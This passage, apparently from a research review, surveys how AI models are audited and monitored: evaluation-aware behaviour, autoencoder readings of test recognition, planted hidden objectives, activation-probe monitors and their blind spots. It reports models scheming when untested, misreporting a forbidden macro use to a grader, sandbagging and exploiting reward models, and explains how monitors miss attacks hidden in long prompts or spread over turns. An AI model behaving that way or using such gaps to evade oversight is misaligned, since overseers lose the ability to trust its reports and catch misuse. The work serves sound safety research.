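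These results don't suggest that strongly dissociated models are common, but four models are too few to estimate a rate. The test also differed from the one on the constructed pairs. Without a harmful reference for the released models, the researchers had to find the steering direction another way.

### Good conduct that depends on recognising a test

A model that behaves well in a test may behave well everywhere, or only when it detects a test. If an auditor's only probes are questions that both kinds of model detect as tests, one model of each kind can match on every probe and still behave differently in ordinary use. The two models are then functional aliases relative to those questions, and an ordinary conversation can be a separating future.

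Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this difference. Let P(T) be the average score for some behaviour when tasks appear in test-like contexts, and P(D) the average when the same tasks appear in contexts that resemble ordinary use. Then

ED = P(T) − P(D).

An average over both kinds of context cannot determine ED. Suppose model A refuses every harmful request in test-like contexts and none in ordinary ones, while model B refuses half the requests in both. An evaluation that draws equally from the two contexts gives both models a score of 0.5, but ED is 1 for A and 0 for B. Reporting a separate average for each context solves this problem. An audit that uses only test-like contexts cannot determine ED either, because it never measures P(D).

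How much this matters depends on the claim. If a model solves a hard problem in a test, the claim that it can solve the problem holds for any value of ED. A claim about how often it does so in ordinary use is weaker, and a claim that some behaviour stays below a limit may be wrong. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If ED is −0.20, the rate in use is 5% + 20% = 25%, so the claim is false.

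A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, provides evidence that behaviour can change. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, training against scheming reduced covert actions in tests but also made the model more aware of its situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning, so some of the improvement seems to depend on awareness of the test. How much would remain in ordinary use is unknown, because a test without this reasoning still differs from an ordinary conversation in other ways.

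To estimate ED, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replaying the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use, then removing suspected cues one at a time to see which ones change the behaviour. Independent raters first try to tell the two kinds of context apart. If they can't, the model still might, since it may detect features that people miss. Some tasks have no counterpart in ordinary use, and for these the researchers recommend calling ED undetermined.

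### Reading unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic used a tool to look for such cases when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool in detail.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation h and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers score the result as

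fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect.

The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions omit some information about the activations. A description can also score well without being true or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text so that the descriptions would start out readable. They found little evidence that the models later developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

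To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader read descriptions of the activations at those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions did. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts, so grader errors alone could produce low rates. Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, two (4%) were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, none of the model's responses stated that it was in a test.

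The researchers could not check these readings against the model's actual beliefs, so they tested whether the readings moved in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried, although several differences were within noise. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steering vector directly changes the activations that the verbalizer describes.

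The rates are useful for comparing evaluations but do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In one evaluation, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model openly stated that it recognized the test more often than the autoencoder detected this recognition. The 50 tokens often did not include the short passage where the model said so, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test.

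The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text, such as references to a historical figure whom the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur across several tokens are more reliable than those that don't. The researchers could check statements about the text against the text itself, but they could not check statements about what the model was thinking in the same way.

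They therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest explanations, which they test by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, testers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the sum, and a separate analysis of how features affected the output supported this explanation.

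### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's published audits from 2026 combine behavioural tests with readings of activations and some interventions. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the team steered the model away from representing a test during nine alignment evaluations. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from training in which the model used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable stating that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an autoencoder's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, according to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, the model said it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

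Vishwarupe and colleagues find that public reports already contain the data needed to estimate ED, but rarely in the same place. For example, Anthropic's autoencoder work found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The same signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions and in below 1% of real conversations. However, Anthropic did not measure how the model behaved on matching tasks in ordinary contexts, so these figures do not show whether recognition changed its behaviour.

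### Auditing games with planted objectives

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others, describes a well-known example. The model in that study tries to get high ratings from the *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training, by exploiting its supposed errors. Three of the four auditing teams found this objective.

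*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the game as a success for interpretability tools, because the teams with them did much better than a team without access to the training data. This comparison does not separate the value of the tools from the value of the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data.

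They removed this advantage by asking an AI agent to audit a similar model with only a chat interface and a natural language autoencoder. The agent could identify the objective, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the model had added chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known errors in reward models.

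Two choices may have made the result look better than an auditor could expect with an unfamiliar model. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found a relevant feature, and an autoencoder at a later layer did not reveal the objective. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, after finding that the earlier rules gave too little.

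Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end.

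With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised the rate to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. *White-box* tools, which read or change activations, were less useful. On models trained on documents and given the simpler training against confession, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. When that training was stronger, they made the agent slightly worse. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession.

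The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. In models that cheat by writing code to match specific test cases, sparse autoencoders revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles instead of testing for the cheating. A better auditor might learn more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during normal training, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's representations.

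Black-box auditing, which uses only inputs and outputs, has also failed in some games. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and others, it was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether readings help to predict a model's future behaviour. They began with unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30.

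A predictor model was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change a target model's behaviour. In some runs it could also use natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved its predictions for either target model. Changing the predictor or searching for better settings did not help.

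The readings often described both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but rarely linked them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated such a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow interventions, because a predictor that could intervene could come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore applies only to static readings when the auditor can already see the conversation. The tools may still be useful for discovering a hidden objective, where the auditor does not yet know what to look for.

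### Can an audit verify that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot verify claims such as "this model has no hidden objective", because a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model without one. They accept that behavioural evidence is often enough for narrower claims, such as those about bias or the presence of an ability. They object to laws and policies that treat such evidence as proof that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent.

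One proposed remedy is to combine three kinds of evidence from inside the model: a linear probe, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum standards in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence could not be reproduced.

Jiang and colleagues' fixed probe would have exceeded that AUROC on every dissociated model, although it measured something easier than the concealment Seth and Sankarapu have in mind. They address this kind of worry by requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree. Agreement would make a mistake less likely, but the general limit on finite checks also applies to readings from inside a model.

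White-box audits have successfully found planted objectives. Seth and Sankarapu also cite probes that distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. These results show that auditors can sometimes find something hidden. A failed search is better evidence that a behaviour is absent when the auditor would have been more likely to find it if it were present.

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has the behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22%, the average across tools for the hardest AuditBench models, it falls only to about 8%. The real figures are less certain, because every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark did not measure false alarms.

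Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if, among other things, behavioural evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without evidence from inside the model. AuditBench gives them some reason to, since its best tools were behavioural. But even the best one missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, and no tool of either kind helped much on the hardest models. An auditor with enough access should therefore use both kinds and, if they find nothing, report only that the search failed.

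### What an audit report should state

Vishwarupe and colleagues list minimum requirements for reports on how a model behaves in different contexts, including the model version, sample sizes, uncertainty and any excluded cases. The report of an audit that also uses probes and interventions needs more detail, so that readers can work out which aliases the audit might have missed.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
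|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact behaviour, the acceptable limit, the model version, and the prompts and tools around the model | A different deployment may behave differently |
| Probes | Each probe's type, layer, position and threshold, and every behavioural test | The fixed probe of Jiang and colleagues averaged over the response and missed a difference at the end of the prompt |
| Fitting data | The source of the activations, the labels, and other properties that match the labels | A probe for harmful answers may detect the wording of a refusal |
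| Futures tried | The number and source of prompts, whether they resemble tests or ordinary use, and any search for adversarial text or further training | Models that match on fixed prompts may differ on others |
| Interventions | The layer, position, size and duration of each change, and how the auditor chose it | Some changes produce effects that never occur in normal use |
| Controls | Results for random changes of the same size and, if possible, for a comparison model | Any large enough change can alter the output |

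The auditor should set thresholds before seeing the results and report failed tests as well as successful ones. If the auditor had no access to activations or could not construct realistic ordinary contexts, the report should say so next to each claim this affects.

For the dissociated Gemma model, such a report could state that the model complied with none of 60 direct harmful requests. If those requests were a random sample, the true compliance rate could still be as high as about 5%. The report would also state that chosen changes at one middle layer produced compliance on 54 of 100 requests, compared with 3 of 100 for the base model and none for random changes of the same size. These results would let a developer claim that the model usually refuses direct requests of this kind, but not that it would still refuse if its activations were changed.

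## Monitoring a model in use

After a model is released, its users choose the inputs that follow a given state, but the developer can keep checking the model with a monitor. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published accounts of using activation probes as monitors. These probes are designed to detect misuse by users, such as planning cyberattacks, rather than hidden objectives in the model itself.

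### How a probe raises an alarm

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As the model writes its reply, a linear probe scores every token. In the team's experiments, probes that read every layer worked better than those that read only some. A single token can get a high score by accident, so the monitor follows a moving average:

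average(t) = α·score(t) + (1 − α)·average(t−1).

With α at 0.1, for example, one token that scores 5 after a long run of tokens at −2 raises the average only to −1.3. Ten such tokens in a row raise it to about 2.6.

An average above the threshold does not stop the reply. It sends the exchange to a second classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges from their text, and the system combines the two results:

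final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Only a high final score leads to a refusal. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second reading, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same two stages for cyber misuse. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. Security professionals can apply for an exemption, so the same probe reading may lead to a block for one user but not another.

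Probes use so little computation that they can screen all of a model's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattacks, which read the user's prompt at one middle layer. One version of the system lets a prompt through if its probe score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a Gemini model. Sending 8% of the prompts to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide. The team says its findings informed the probes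 that Google now uses in Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues set a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. The weights are 50 for flagging an ordinary request, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a legitimate security question. The large weight on ordinary requests makes sense because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

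### Long prompts and averaged scores

A probe's accuracy can depend as much on how it combines the scores of individual tokens as on the scores themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks they placed in very long prompts full of harmless code.

Suppose a probe scores harmless tokens at −1, and a malicious request consists of 100 tokens that each score 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request raises the average score from −1 to −0.9993. With a tolerance of 0.001, the prompts with and without the request have matching averages, although the model may respond to them quite differently. They leave the model in states that are functional aliases relative to the average score.

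A probe that takes the highest token score instead of the average would separate the two prompts. However, among 900,000 harmless tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

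### Evidence for probes, and a test on agents

Probes have detected deception very well in some tests. Jayabahu reports that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others (2025) trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and that these probes detected strategic deception in new settings with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that simple linear probes could detect when backdoored models, which are trained to misbehave only on a certain cue, were about to misbehave. As in AuditBench, the behaviour was planted, which may have made it easier to detect.

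A test on agents, models that act by calling tools such as email or banking software, was less favourable. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-use tasks that includes attacks such as prompt injection, in which the data the agent reads contain malicious instructions. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent's next tool call would be wrong, using only tasks without attacks.

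They compared the probes with uncertainty scores that need no training. One is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens, averaged over the tokens in the tool call. The table gives the probe's AUROC, then entropy's.

| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
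| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Entropy did better than the probes in all twelve cases. In four of them, the probes beat another uncertainty score, based on how often four generated versions of a step agree. Most of the differences could be due to chance, since only six of 72 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. All six involve Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where the probe ranked the tool calls slightly worse than chance.

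The attacks can't fully explain why the probes did worse than entropy, since the probes also did worse on tasks without attacks. The three models together supplied only 1,027 training examples, which Bhandari and Lingthep divided further by model and by step, so the probes had little training data. The probes also had a harder task, because they read the last token before the tool call, whereas entropy is computed from the call itself. Getting a result earlier is of little practical use, because a monitor could compute the entropy after the agent writes the call and still block it before it runs.

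These results concern wrong tool calls, not lies, so they do not contradict the high AUROCs for deception. But they are a good reason to compare any probe with a simple uncertainty score before relying on it.

### A high AUROC with no detections

AUROC summarises how well a probe ranks cases across all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one or two thresholds, set high enough to keep false alarms rare. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94 score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.94, but a monitor allowed at most five false alarms per hundred harmless cases would need a threshold too high to catch any harmful case.

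Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found nearly the same result, also on AgentDojo. The monitors read an agent's activations just after a tool had returned text with a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had set beforehand for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao treats these results as provisional because the study plan required at least 40 cases in which the agent obeyed.

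Some of the gap comes from counting false alarms per task rather than per attempt. Gao let the agent attempt each task ten times, and counted a false alarm if any of the safe attempts scored above the threshold. If each of ten safe attempts has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A threshold chosen for its low false-alarm rate on single attempts can therefore produce far too many false alarms on whole tasks.

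Monitors that combined activations with the visible text were more useful in two of Gao's other tests. At thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 64% of high-stakes messages and 72% of requests a model was about to refuse. Even these monitors missed more than their AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 might suggest.

### What 3,000 clean tests allow

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 sessions at random, has people check each of them, and finds no harmful session that the monitor missed. If misses occur at a true rate q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

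q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

This is the same 95% limit as for the auditor who found no harm in 3,000 conversations, and it still allows almost 1,000 misses a day if the model handles a million sessions a day. To lower the limit to one miss a day, people would have to check about three million sessions without finding a miss.

If all 3,000 test cases were harmful and the monitor caught every one, the 0.1% limit applies only to harmful sessions. If 1,000 of the day's million sessions are harmful, the developer should expect at most about one miss a day. However, developers usually have to write or generate most of their harmful test cases, so such a test is less likely to reflect real use than one based on a random sample of traffic.

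Random samples often miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to enter a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 3,000 completions has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Monitoring all traffic avoids this problem, but only for behaviour the monitor can recognise.

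The same arithmetic limits how strict a threshold a developer can justify. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. Gao calculates that m must be at least 59 for 95% confidence that at most 5% of new harmless cases will score higher, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% false alarm rate requires 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. A rate of 0.05% would require about 6,000 harmless cases at the same confidence level.

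All these figures assume that sessions in use are independent and come from the same population as the test cases. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that the small numerical differences caused by running a model with another batch size or precision do not harm probes that read the prompt. Other differences between testing and use matter more. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the training data for monitoring probes are almost always synthetic. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that developers keep changing deployed models while the probe stays the same. People who want to misuse a model also repeat whatever worked before, so one kind of miss can quickly become common.

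### Memory summaries in long-running agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and each step can trigger a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent, a task with 500 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

The record of a long task can also become longer than a model can read at once, so an agent may replace the older parts with a summary. The keys and values for the summary then replace those for the older parts. The agent may still give the same current answer but respond differently to later events.

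The coin experiments by Li and colleagues give an idea of how large the change could be. When asked about the next toss, Qwen3.8-27B gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of 28 observations and a summary of such a record the weight of 107. Suppose an agent treats its own experience in the same way. It has used a data service 64 times, the service has failed half the time, and the agent's instructions are to switch to another service if it estimates the failure rate at more than 60%. The next 16 attempts all fail. With the record in memory, the estimate rises from 50% to

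(14 + 16) / (28 + 16) = 68%,

and the agent switches. With the summary, it rises to

(53.5 + 16) / (107 + 16) = 57%,

and the agent carries on. A probe that reads the estimate just before and just after the replacement returns 50% both times. The two states are functional aliases relative to that probe, and the 16 failures are a separating future.

Li and colleagues did not test agents at work, and in several of their models the summary influenced answers less than the record did, so the example does not predict what a particular agent would do. They list memory summaries among the ways people deliberately set a model's beliefs, and argue that developers should judge these methods by how the model behaves afterwards. Telling an agent to write down its counts before answering may also help, since this mostly removed the difference in the coin experiments.

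A summary can also leave something out. If a user says at the start, "Ask me before deleting anything", and the summary omits this, the agent may behave exactly as before until there is something to delete.

### Monitors that separate different cases

Another monitor helps only if it separates cases that the existing ones confuse. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that probes and text classifiers do this for each other. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful answers, a probe combined with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. This pair also did better than a pair of text classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same test data, which may exaggerate the benefit. However, equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier. Testers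 made about 198,000 attempts to get past the production system and found one serious vulnerability.

Gao describes a theoretical limit on what a probe can add. Because a model computes its activations from the text, a monitor that sees all the text and uses it perfectly can do at least as well as any monitor of the activations. Real text classifiers fall far short of this, so a probe can still help. Once a summary has replaced a record, though, the agent's activations may no longer contain what the summary left out. A monitor with access to the old record could detect that the instruction about deleting files is missing from the summary.

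Running the second classifier only on sessions that the probe escalates saves money, but the system then misses any harmful session with a low probe score, even if the second classifier could easily tell it from a harmless one. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful sessions and the second classifier confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A developer could also run the second classifier on a random sample of low-scoring sessions to estimate how often the probe misses harmful sessions that the classifier would catch.

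### Test continuations during a task

A developer can also look for aliases directly by copying an agent's state at intervals and running the copy on a few test inputs. A good time to do this is when a summary replaces a record, because the developer can give the same inputs to a copy with the record and a copy with the summary, then compare the results. For the agent with the data service, reports of several failures in a row would reveal the difference.

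Experiments by Li and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues support the principle, but neither study tested a deployed agent, so we do not know how many harmful changes such checks would catch.

The checks find only differences that the chosen inputs bring out. If one in a hundred plausible continuations separates two states, a check of twenty random continuations has an 18% chance of including one that does. Twenty continuations of 200 tokens each add 4,000 tokens to every check, which is manageable for occasional use but a lot of computation at every step. The copy must not send real emails or delete real files, so the developer has to simulate its tools, and the model may identify the simulation as a test. Checks aimed at a specific risk, such as a forgotten instruction, are probably a better use of the same computation than random ones.

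### Familiar answers produced in unfamiliar ways

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for cases where a model gives a normal-looking output for abnormal reasons. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center described the idea in 2022. A detector learns what the model's internal activity looks like on a set of trusted runs, rather than learning from examples of bad behaviour. It raises an alarm when the activity behind a new output is too different.

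In a simple version, the developer collects activations from trusted refusals and calculates their average and how they vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance of a new activation (x, y) from the trusted ones is

D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²).

For (1, 1) this is about 1, and for (1, −1) it is 20. Each coordinate on its own is equally ordinary in both, but the second combination almost never occurs in the trusted runs. If both activations lead to a refusal, a monitor that checks only the output treats them alike, but this detector flags the second.

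Jiang and colleagues built dissociated models that refused harmful requests although their middle-layer activations resembled those of an openly harmful model. Such a detector, if based on the original models' refusals, would probably flag these activations as unusual, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this. If the developer had taken the trusted runs from a dissociated model instead, the detector would have treated the same activations as normal.

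Liu and Chen's test for hidden pathways comes closest to a direct trial, because it compares the activity behind an answer with the activity in natural runs that give the same answer. It handled unusual combinations of neurons poorly. A distance like D² accounts for such combinations, but estimating it for thousands of coordinates requires many trusted runs.

An unusual activation also doesn't necessarily indicate harm. A new subject, a rare language or a very long prompt could produce one, and a detector that flagged them all would overwhelm the people or classifiers that check its alarms. Cunningham and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, so we can't estimate from their results on real traffic how many false alarms an anomaly detector would raise.
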